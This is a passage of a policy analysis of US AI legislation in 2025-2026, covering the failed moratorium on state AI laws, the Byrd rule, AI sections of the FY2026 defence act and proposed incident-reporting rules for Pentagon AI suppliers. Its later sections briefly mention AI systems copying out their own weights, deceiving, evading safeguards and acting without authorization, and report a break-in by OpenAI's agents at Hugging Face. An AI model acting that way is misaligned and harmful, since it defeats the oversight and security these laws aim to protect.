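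The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Later that year, its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

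Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rule to replace the state laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted federal protections for children and online privacy first. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar argument about consumer protection. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the moratorium, reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* that 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators also opposed it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that earlier laws putting innovation first, such as free trade agreements, had "had consequences for the American people".

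The patchwork argument is a reasonable case for a federal standard but a much weaker one for a moratorium alone. One good federal rule would help a company that struggles with fifty different reporting rules, but the House text offered no such rule during its ten-year moratorium. The China argument is harder to assess because many of the state laws were too new to have had much effect.

### What the Byrd rule keeps out

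The Senate adopted the Byrd rule in the mid-1980s because committees had begun to put unrelated measures into reconciliation bills, where opponents could not filibuster them. Senator Robert Byrd complained of 122 such items in a single bill. The rule does not apply in the House, which could therefore pass a plain ban on state AI laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains the six tests for "extraneous" matter. A senator can object to a provision that fails any of them, and the presiding officer rules on the objection on the advice of the nonpartisan Senate parliamentarian. A successful objection removes only the offending text. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Staff usually argue over doubtful provisions with the parliamentarian beforehand and rewrite those she advises against.

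The table applies the tests to two hypothetical provisions, one requiring frontier developers to report incidents and one funding the agency that receives the reports.

| A provision is extraneous if it... | Duty to report | Money for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| does not change spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money | Fails, unless fines bring in revenue | Passes if the bill itself provides the money |
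| adds to the deficit when its committee has missed its budget target | Passes | Passes if the committee has met its target |
| is outside the committee's jurisdiction | Probably passes if the Commerce Committee writes it | Probably passes on the same condition |
| has budget effects that are "merely incidental" to its policy effects | Almost certainly fails | Probably passes |
| adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, without savings to offset this | Passes | Passes if the money runs out in time |
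| changes Social Security | Passes | Passes |

The "merely incidental" test causes many of the disputes, because it compares a provision's effect on the budget with its effect on everything else. Even large sums can count as incidental. In 2021 the test kept a $15 minimum wage out of a reconciliation bill, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a nearly identical proposal would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years. In 2015 the parliamentarian advised that Republicans could not use reconciliation to repeal the requirement to have health insurance. Republicans instead cut the tax penalty for being uninsured to zero, which she accepted.

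A reporting duty would probably fail for the same reason the minimum wage did. Adding fines might get it past the first test, but they would raise very little from a few dozen companies, and the duty's purpose would still be to change what developers do. The zero-penalty approach would not help either, because it worked by adjusting an existing tax.

A provision giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, say, $50 million to receive and analyse reports would be much safer under the reconciliation rules, because spending money is its main purpose. The bill would have to provide the money directly, since authorizing a later Congress to provide it doesn't change spending. Detailed instructions for running the programme might still be removed if they didn't affect its cost. Congress could therefore use reconciliation to fund an incident reporting office, but probably not to require anyone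 to report to it.

Drafters therefore turn rules into conditions on funds. The first test allows changes to the "terms and conditions" of spending, and eligibility criteria usually qualify if removing them would change the cost. A sponsor of AI incident reporting could offer a tax credit for data centres only to developers that report incidents. As with the Huawei ban, a company could avoid the duty by giving up the benefit. The parliamentarian might also decide that the credit was a pretext and its cost incidental.

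### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had to make the moratorium pass these tests. On 5 June his committee released a version tied to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service to places without it. Roll Call (2025) reported that his text added $500 million to the programme for AI infrastructure and required states to pause their AI regulations to be eligible. Congress had used the same method in 1984, when it told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose some of their highway money.

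In the first Senate draft, the ban still applied whether or not a state took the broadband money, according to *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban. Cruz then tied the ban more closely to the funds and renamed it a "temporary pause". Over the weekend of 21 June, the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that the revised provision satisfied the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech (2025) called her advice a surprise.

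The new wording started an argument about how much federal money would depend on accepting the pause. Cruz's committee said the pause was voluntary and applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million. But BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the text referred to money available under "this section", which could mean the whole programme. Cantwell gave Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The federal government had promised Utah $317 million, but the state had not yet passed any of it on to broadband companies. Utah also had a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the pause before it could pass the money on, even if it wanted none of the new funds. If it refused, the Commerce Department could take the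 $317 million back and offer it again with the condition attached.

As an opponent, Cantwell had every reason to choose the most alarming reading, but two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI also thought a court would most likely read the text that way (Arnold and Bullock, 2025, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*). Lutnick also said the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a small optional grant could hardly have done. The new money averaged $10 million per state, and a large state could easily have turned that down to keep its AI laws. The narrow reading was easier to defend as a condition on spending, but it would have left the moratorium fairly weak.

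According to PYMNTS's *Senate Parliamentarian Raises Doubts About Provision Banning State AI Rules*, Bloomberg reported on 26 June that MacDonough had told Cruz to rewrite the provision because it might break the rules after all. The Center for American Progress thought the 27 June draft dealt with most of the complaints about existing broadband money, but Arnold and Bullock thought the problem remained.

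The second problem they found was that the text said no covered state "may enforce" its AI laws, in addition to telling the Commerce Department to withhold money. Courts had read similar words in a 1978 airline law as letting companies sue to block state rules. An AI developer facing a state lawsuit could therefore have used the pause as a defence, whatever the department did about the grant. Arnold and Bullock argued that a grant's terms could include a promise not to enforce AI laws, but not new legal rights for companies outside the grant. The Senate removed the provision before anyone had to settle the question.

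### The five-year compromise

By late June the moratorium's more immediate problem was a lack of Republican votes. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and some worried about losing broadband grants. Blackburn had a local reason to object, because Tennessee, home to much of the country music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from using AI to imitate artists' voices. She also had some leverage, because two other Republicans, Thom Tillis and Rand Paul, already opposed the whole budget bill, and Republican leaders could lose only one more vote and still pass it.

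On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal that cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name or likeness. The exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

That condition could have undone the exemption. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, published the same evening, that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is arguably disproportionate by design. They concluded that the exemption would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted it to. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, viewed the deal more favourably in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that the text already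 exempted general laws and the deal simply named some of them. Even if that was the drafters' intention, a state would have had to defend its law in court against companies that could spend heavily on lawyers.

More than 130 organisations working on child safety and consumer protection objected to the burden test. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening. In a statement to MeriTalk she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

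### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama", the long series of quick votes on amendments near the end of a reconciliation debate. Blackburn, with Cantwell's support, offered an amendment to strike the whole AI provision. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, and the Senate adopted the amendment twenty minutes later (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Cruz voted for it, and only Tillis voted against it.

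The moratorium had more support than the 99 to 1 vote to remove it suggests. The president, the House majority, large business groups and the chairman of the responsible committee had all backed some version of it. But Democrats had 47 votes, so they needed only four Republicans to remove it. Blackburn was one, and the others were probably easy to find once her deal had failed. Senators who liked the moratorium would then have had to go on record against child safety groups and their own state's attorney general to support a provision that was going to lose anyway. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz as admitting that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". He blamed "outside interests" for the failure of the deal.

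Passing the budget bill also mattered more to party leaders than the ban did. The Senate passed the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. With margins this narrow, few Republicans would have wanted to risk the tax cuts in a fight over state AI laws.

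The moratorium was first weakened from a ten-year ban to a five-year condition on funds, then defeated on its merits, not crowded out. The choice of vehicle mattered a great deal, because a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and so does an amendment to remove something from it. The moratorium was protected from such amendments on the House floor but not in the Senate. Later in 2025, its supporters tried the defence bill, where leaders normally prevent such amendments to the compromise text.

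The vote is also weak evidence that the Senate would reject every kind of preemption. Blackburn had objected to overriding state laws before federal ones existed, and by June 2026 she was reportedly leading talks on preemption in exchange for new federal laws. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* described a package that would override state AI laws only on subjects that new federal laws covered, such as children's online safety. The FRONTIER Act also pairs preemption with federal duties on AI developers.

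### A funding condition without Congress

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that again tied broadband money to state AI laws. He directed the Commerce Department to withhold some BEAD funds from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous", and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The withholding applies only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband construction.

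An executive order avoids the Byrd rule and a Senate vote, but it has a weaker legal basis than a statute because Congress controls federal spending and normally sets the conditions on grants. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia also objected. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts. The states can also point out that the Senate voted to remove a similar condition, though a court might give little weight to a vote on a different text.

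## The FY2026 defence act: AI security rules enacted, preemption left out

After the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, the moratorium's supporters tried to put preemption into the FY2026 NDAA. They failed again, but negotiators accepted many milder AI provisions. ETO, the Georgetown University group that runs the AGORA database, counted 37 AI-related sections in the act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), that was nearly three times as many AI measures as in the previous year's act.

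Many of these sections encourage the military to use AI, for example to maintain vehicles or plan logistics. One requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI companies that supply it. None requires a developer without defence or intelligence contracts to secure its models, test them or report incidents.

### From two drafts to one act

The House passed its version of the bill on 10 September 2025, and the Senate its own on 9 October. The two Armed Services committees negotiated the final text without a formal conference, a practice the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the "new normal", and published it on 7 December.

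Biometric Update's *Congress charts diverging paths on AI in FY 2026 defense bills* described the House and Senate drafts in July 2025 as two sharply different approaches to military AI. The Senate mostly prevailed on AI governance. All five sections of the act's AI subtitle and the security framework for suppliers have counterparts in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee sent to the floor that July. The House contributed the department-wide AI security policy and some of the ideas behind the steering committee on advanced AI.

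A House subcommittee draft, summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, would have required a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of a product's components. Suppliers would presumably have had to provide much of that information. The enacted section on the same subject calls only for a Pentagon policy that addresses supply chain attacks, among other threats. This is weaker, though perhaps only mildly, since there is little agreement on what such a list should contain for an AI model.

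### What the five main security sections require

| Section | What it requires | Who has to comply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A cybersecurity policy for the military's AI | The Defense Department | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI, carried into contracts | The department, then its AI contractors | None for the framework or the contract terms; a progress update by 16 June 2026 |
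| 1532 | Removal of AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer | The department, and contractors in their defence work | 17 January 2026 |
| 1535 | A steering committee on advanced AI | Senior defence officials | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |
| 6601 | Guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage | The National Security Agency (NSA) must write it; nobody has to follow it | None |

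According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy under section 1512 must cover attacks specific to AI, including tampering with a model, copying it through repeated queries, and "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Separately, the department must review its current practices, including the risks from AI software that staff use without permission, and report its findings to the Armed Services committees. These duties all fall on the department, and would affect suppliers only if the Pentagon wrote parts of the policy into its contracts.

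Section 1513 is the provision that affects American AI companies. The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI that the department acquires, covering insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. The Secretary "shall" then amend the DFARS, the Pentagon's contract rules, "or take other similar action" to make suppliers follow the framework. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the protected items include source code, training data and model weights, and the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. That would be a very high standard for a company used to protecting ordinary commercial software.

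The framework must also include "incident reporting procedures". Congress did not define an incident, name the office that would receive reports or set a time limit for reporting, so the act does not itself require companies to report anything. The Pentagon could add that requirement when it writes the contract terms.

Section 1532 bans AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, by High Flyer, the investment firm that funds it, or by any company in which High Flyer holds at least 20%. The section is much narrower than the 2018 Huawei ban, to which the law firm Freshfields compares it. The Huawei use ban covers a contractor's whole business. Under section 1532, a contractor may not use DeepSeek's models "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department, so its marketing staff can still use them for other work. The section also does not require bidders to declare what they use.

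According to the enacted wording in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the Secretary only has to "consider" guidance against AI from other companies with links to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If he issues it, contractors must comply. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section more strongly, as also prohibiting systems from those countries. The Secretary can also waive the bans case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions. A separate section orders DeepSeek's removal from intelligence agencies' systems.

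The steering committee in section 1535 covers the broadest subject. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it together, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, study what rival countries are doing and plan defences. Its strategy has to assess whether humans could still override such systems (DefenseScoop, 2025). The committee must meet at least every three months, publish the unclassified part of its report and disband by the end of 2027.

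The Senate draft had called the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and defined AGI as systems that could "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) shows that negotiators changed the name and dropped the definition. This probably doesn't weaken the provision, because the committee now has to plan for any system beyond today's, and its members cannot put off the work by arguing about whether something counts as AGI. The final version also added the quarterly meetings and the work on human override, and dropped a passage on ways of paying for AGI, such as loans and purchase commitments.

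Section 6601 is the only one of the five written to help protect AI developers in general. It requires the NSA to work out how foreign governments might steal or sabotage advanced AI and to issue advice on stopping them. Help from companies is voluntary. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) shows that the NSA can choose who receives the advice and can classify it, so a small laboratory without security clearances might never see the most useful parts. The guidance could still gain some force later if the Pentagon copied it into the supplier framework.

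### The supplier framework before and after negotiation

Negotiators mostly strengthened the supplier framework. It is a good test of whether they diluted the AI rules because it threatened to cost companies money, which made softening likely, and because the Senate committee's wording is available for comparison.

| Point | Senate committee, July 2025 | Enacted, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
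| Putting the framework into contracts | The Secretary "may" do so | The Secretary "shall" do so | Stronger |
| Protection against the most capable attackers | Frameworks for contractors must contain suitable security levels | The framework must impose suitable requirements on contractors | Stronger |
| Who those attackers are | Names the intelligence and defence agencies of rival powers as examples | Refers only to "cyber threat actors" | Vaguer |
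| Insider risk | Workforce risks in general | Risks to and from the Defense Department's workforce | Narrower |
| Agreements covered | Defence contracts | Defence contracts and "other" agreements | Broader |
| Link between the company's AI work and the agreement | Loosely worded | The company must do the work under the agreement | Probably narrower |
| Deadline for the framework | None | None | Unchanged |

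The change from "may" to "shall" matters most, because the Senate wording would have let the Pentagon write a framework without imposing it on suppliers. Adding "other" agreements is also useful, because the Pentagon often buys new technology through flexible deals called "other transactions", which the DFARS mostly does not govern.

Two of the changes could shrink the framework's reach. The enacted section mentions insider risk only for the department's own workforce, although an AI company employee who copies the weights is a more obvious danger than a soldier who does. The Pentagon could probably still cover the company's employees under theft and supply chain risk.

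The second concerns the definition of a covered company, which is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under its agreement with the department. A developer that trains a model for the general market and later sells the Pentagon access to it is certainly hosting or deploying the model under that agreement. It could argue that the rules should not reach its research computers because it did the training beforehand, for other customers. But the definition of the protected technology includes the components involved in developing a system, which suggests that the rules do reach those computers. The Pentagon will have to settle this when it writes the contract terms.

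Both versions contain the same concessions to industry. The Secretary must tailor the requirements narrowly and weigh their security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. The act added a duty to seek collaboration with companies and universities on the framework. This duty may be what remains of a separate Senate section on a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI.

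On balance, Congress did not dilute the section between committee and enactment. Its main weakness was there from the start. The framework must contain a timetable for carrying it out, but the act sets no deadline for the Pentagon to finish the framework. Congress also told the Pentagon to build on CMMC where feasible, so the framework could inherit that scheme's slow pace and its exemption for off-the-shelf products.

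### What the Pentagon has done so far

It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon has missed any of these deadlines, because most of what Congress asked for goes to congressional committees rather than the public. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reviewed progress for the Institute for Law & AI at the end of June. They found no public sign that the department had set up the steering committee by 1 April, or that the committee had ever met. The department does not have to announce either, so it may have met the deadline without saying so publicly.

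The committee also has no budget or staff of its own. Even if it started on time, it might hold only three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who would write an adequate report but put off the difficult disagreements. Attention from even one senator can keep the Pentagon from neglecting a minor duty, and in March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the department to brief congressional staff on its plans within 60 days.

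The supplier framework's only fixed date was the progress update due on 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still listed the framework as something to watch for and encouraged outside experts to look for chances to comment. The NSA has no deadline, and the voluntary practices it helped publish in October deal with AI agents that get around their controls, not theft by foreign governments. The DeepSeek ban needed the least work, because its prohibition on contractors applied within 30 days of enactment whether or not the Pentagon had written anything.

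In his AI strategy of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He also set up a board to remove whatever slows the military's adoption of AI. Section 1513 requires Hegseth to weigh security against speed, and he will probably favour speed.

In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Kraus (2026) is more hopeful about security than about safety. He points out that Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely", so the Pentagon and Congress largely agree on cybersecurity, but they agree less on testing whether models behave as intended. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to build a common method for assessing its AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles. Kraus suspects that the Pentagon will apply it less cautiously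 than Congress meant.

Section 1533 also sets a slow schedule. The method is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and experimental systems are exempt. A powerful model that a few dozen intelligence analysts use could therefore fall outside the compulsory assessment. Meanwhile, in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump gave the department 120 days to review its buying procedures so that it could adopt the newest models quickly.

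### How much the act improved AI security

Groups that work on AI risk welcomed the act. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) said that seven of the act's provisions "hit the bull's eye on AI security hazards". Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that security and safety overlap because someone who poisons a model's training data can make it pursue goals its users never intended. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had lobbied for the supplier framework and expected it to give companies a commercial reason to build security in from the start. Both groups were judging their own field's successes, and they wrote about the act's text before anyone could see results.

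Still, the favourable reading has a stronger argument than either group spelled out. Developers often sell the Pentagon much the same model they sell to everyone else. Section 1513 protects the weights of a model the department acquires, and anyone who steals them from the developer's commercial servers also has the military's model. If the Pentagon reads the section as covering those servers too, a developer might have to protect its main products everywhere to keep a defence contract. Congress would then have greatly improved American AI security without going through the commerce committees.

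Congress can also build on a weak provision in later years, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it doing with autonomous weapons. The FY2024 act required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its policy on them, the FY2025 act added yearly reports, and the FY2026 act requires notice within 30 days when officials waive the policy's review process.

The section 1513 framework has serious gaps, however. A developer can avoid it by declining defence work. A developer that accepts defence work has no clear duty to protect a model the Pentagon has not acquired, and a company may use its newest and most capable model internally for months before it goes on sale. The framework is also meant to protect the department from stolen or corrupted AI. It does not require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to tell the government if it could.

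As of December 2026, the less favourable reading fits the evidence better. Of the five sections, only the ban on DeepSeek is known to have changed what a company must do, and few American defence contractors can have depended on it. The supplier framework could prove much more important, but that depends on a department that has no deadline and has said it prefers speed.

The act also covered only matters that the Armed Services committees control, adding duties for the Pentagon and conditions on its suppliers. Congress passed no general duty on developers, so state legislatures remained the main source of binding rules for developers outside defence. Supporters of preemption wanted to remove those state rules.

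### Preemption fails without a vote

Neither chamber had put preemption into its version of the defence bill, so supporters needed negotiators to add it to the compromise text. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republican leaders were considering this. Trump then called for a single federal standard and urged Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass it as a separate bill.

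Senators struck the moratorium from the budget bill in July, but they probably could not have struck preemption from the defence bill if it had got into the compromise text. Opponents would have had to vote against the whole bill to stop it.

But unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Preemption also fell under the commerce committees' jurisdiction, so under the "Four Corners" practice it would have needed the agreement of Maria Cantwell, who had opposed the moratorium. Some Republicans objected too, as did governors and attorneys general from both parties.

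In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption. A few days later negotiators published the compromise without it, despite the president's support. MeriTalk attributed the omission to strong resistance in both parties. Preemption was left out because its supporters lacked the agreement they needed, not because other provisions displaced it. They had lost an earlier vote 99 to 1, but this time negotiators dropped the proposal in private.

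The fight over preemption does not seem to have kept the AI security provisions out of the act, though it easily could have if leaders had dropped everything about AI to save time. Negotiators did leave out the GAIN AI Act, on chip exports, and the long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, but both had their own opponents.

### The executive order and the White House framework

On 11 December 2025, four days after the compromise text appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its broadband funding condition and its task force for suing states were meant to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. The order did not override any state law by itself, since a president can't do that without authority from a statute or the Constitution.

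The order also gave three agencies tasks that could lead to preemption. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.

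That last instruction could in theory produce a national reporting duty for AI developers without new legislation. A court might well strike it down, because Congress gave the commission authority over communications, and an AI model is not obviously a communications service. A commission that mainly wanted to displace state rules would also have little reason to make its own rules demanding.

The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress that would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions were a concession to the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

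The White House published its framework of recommendations on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

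The framework offered more in return for preemption than the House moratorium had, particularly on child safety. It would have barred states from regulating how frontier developers build their models, but did not propose a federal duty on those developers to report incidents or secure their models. The Senate Democrats whose votes it would need had little reason to accept that exchange.

The framework was a set of recommendations, so its supporters still needed a bill to put it into law. Basumallik and colleagues named the FY2027 NDAA as a possible vehicle and expected few others in an election year.

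## The FY2027 defence bill: reporting AI incidents and securing AI suppliers

The FY2026 defence act required the Pentagon to include "incident reporting procedures" in its security framework for AI suppliers, but did not define an incident or set a deadline for reports. In 2026 the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that the Pentagon track its own AI incidents. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed that the Pentagon's AI suppliers report theirs, in some cases within 72 hours.

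It is not yet clear which of these proposals will become law. As of early December, negotiators had not published the compromise text of the FY2027 NDAA, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they might do so within days.

### Slow progress through the Senate

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 May | The House Armed Services Committee publishes its draft |
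| 2 June | Gillibrand introduces her bill on military AI |
| 4 June | The House committee approves the defence bill, 44 to 12 |
| 12 June | The Senate Armed Services Committee approves its own version, 18 to 9 |
| 14 July | A Senate vote to begin debate fails, 50 to 46 |
| 22 July | The House passes its version |
| 29 September | Banks and Gillibrand introduce their insider threat bill |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
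| 3 December | The Senate majority leader starts the process for a bill that includes the NDAA |

Several Democrats on the House committee, including the most senior, Adam Smith, supported the bill in June, but only six Democrats voted for it on the floor in July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported the result as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported 216 to 212.

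The Senate fell ten votes short of the 60 it needed to begin debate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the defence budget. Although the dispute wasn't about AI, it affected the AI proposals because senators can't offer floor amendments to a bill the Senate isn't debating. Floor amendments mattered most for late proposals, such as the one Banks and Gillibrand introduced more than three months after the committee finished its work.

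*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Republican leaders therefore have more reason to finish the bill while they still control both chambers. If negotiators leave an AI requirement out of this year's bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though possibly to a friendlier majority.

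### Incidents in the Pentagon's own AI

The House bill would set up a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. It would cover problems that arise while the department develops, tests, buys, fields or operates AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. If an AI tool that plans supply convoys started inventing road closures, the base that noticed would report the fault, and other bases using the same tool could check for it. The programme might also catch some problems early, because a vulnerability is a weakness that may not have caused harm yet.

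The Pentagon would need information that only its suppliers have, such as whether someone tampered with a model's training data. It could demand this information through the supplier framework in last year's act or rely on suppliers to volunteer it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is part of a broader provision on autonomous weapons and other military AI. According to the committee's summary of its bill, the provision would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and specify standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and "a centralized incident reporting repository". The House programme looks somewhat stronger on incidents because it would require the Pentagon to analyse and fix the problems it finds, whereas a repository might only store the reports.

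Both proposals place duties on the Pentagon, which the Armed Services committees oversee, and negotiators could merge them fairly easily. They are probably the incident reporting proposals most likely to become law.

Both chambers also want the military to adopt AI faster. The House bill would create a framework to speed up security approval and deployment of AI models. The Senate bill calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents (which carry out tasks with little supervision) "at scale and speed", with accompanying security standards. Faster adoption makes incident reporting more valuable, because the military will discover more faults in use instead of in testing.

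The Pentagon might neglect an incident programme, as agencies have neglected other AI duties, but Congress can apply pressure by restricting funds. The committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force Secretary's travel money until he arranges a briefing on a laboratory project. Another section would withhold money for an airborne command post until the Pentagon submits a report on how it plans to buy one. A sponsor could attach a similar condition to the incident programme, or to last year's supplier framework, which has no deadline.

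### Gillibrand's duty to report

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656 (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require the Pentagon to include an incident-reporting clause in its AI contracts. The bill defines seven kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including attempts by a model to copy out its own weights | 72 hours after discovery |
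| Attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information, including through insiders | 72 hours after discovery |
| A compromised supply chain that could affect the model supplied to the Pentagon | 72 hours after discovery |
| Tampering with training data, safety filters, monitoring or updates | 72 hours after discovery |
| A serious weakness, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days after discovery |
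| "Materially concerning model behavior" that the company has not already disclosed | 7 days after discovery |
| Anything else for which the Secretary of Defense thinks timely notice is necessary | No deadline given |

The sixth kind goes well beyond CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law, which covers only attacks on a company's computers. It includes deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards, unauthorized autonomous action and abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. It also includes large improvements in a model's ability to hack computers or automate AI research. A supplier would probably have had to report a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a month after Gillibrand introduced the bill.

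The clause would require a contractor to report incidents involving any model it "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", including models the Pentagon does not buy. A developer that sold the Pentagon an older model would therefore have to report alarming behaviour in a newer one that only its own staff could use. Last year's supplier framework has no clear duty of this kind. For the companies it covers, Gillibrand's clause would come close to a general duty to report AI incidents.

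The bill would require the Pentagon to put the clause into new contracts from 30 days after enactment and add it to existing ones within 90 days. The Pentagon would also have 90 days to issue guidance with examples of reportable incidents, so a company that signed a contract in the second month might have to report an incident before seeing the guidance. Existing contracts could be harder to change on time, because a contractor may ask for something in return.

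The weakest part of the clause is its definition of who is covered. It would apply to suppliers of "frontier" models, which the Secretary of Defense would apparently designate after consulting other officials. There is no threshold for contract value or computing power. If a Secretary who disliked the duty designated no models, the clause would bind nobody. The Treasury similarly removed most of the Corporate Transparency Act's effect through an exemption, but it had to justify that exemption, whereas a Secretary who designated no models might not have to give reasons.

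A contractor would also have reason to interpret the duty narrowly. Its report would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the department would have to pass it on to several other offices, including the contracting officer for the company's contract. Gillibrand's reporting section requires procedures to protect trade secrets and classified information, but it has no protection like CIRCIA's against lawsuits, and none against lost business. It also sets no fines, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its usual remedies for breach of contract.

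Contractors could reasonably complain that the sixth category is vague. The Pentagon dropped a similarly vague reporting duty from CMMC, its cybersecurity certification scheme. AI developers routinely test for deceptive behaviour and often find some, so they would need to know how serious it must be to require a report. Almost every major new model is also better at hacking than the last, so developers might have to report most new models within a week of testing them.

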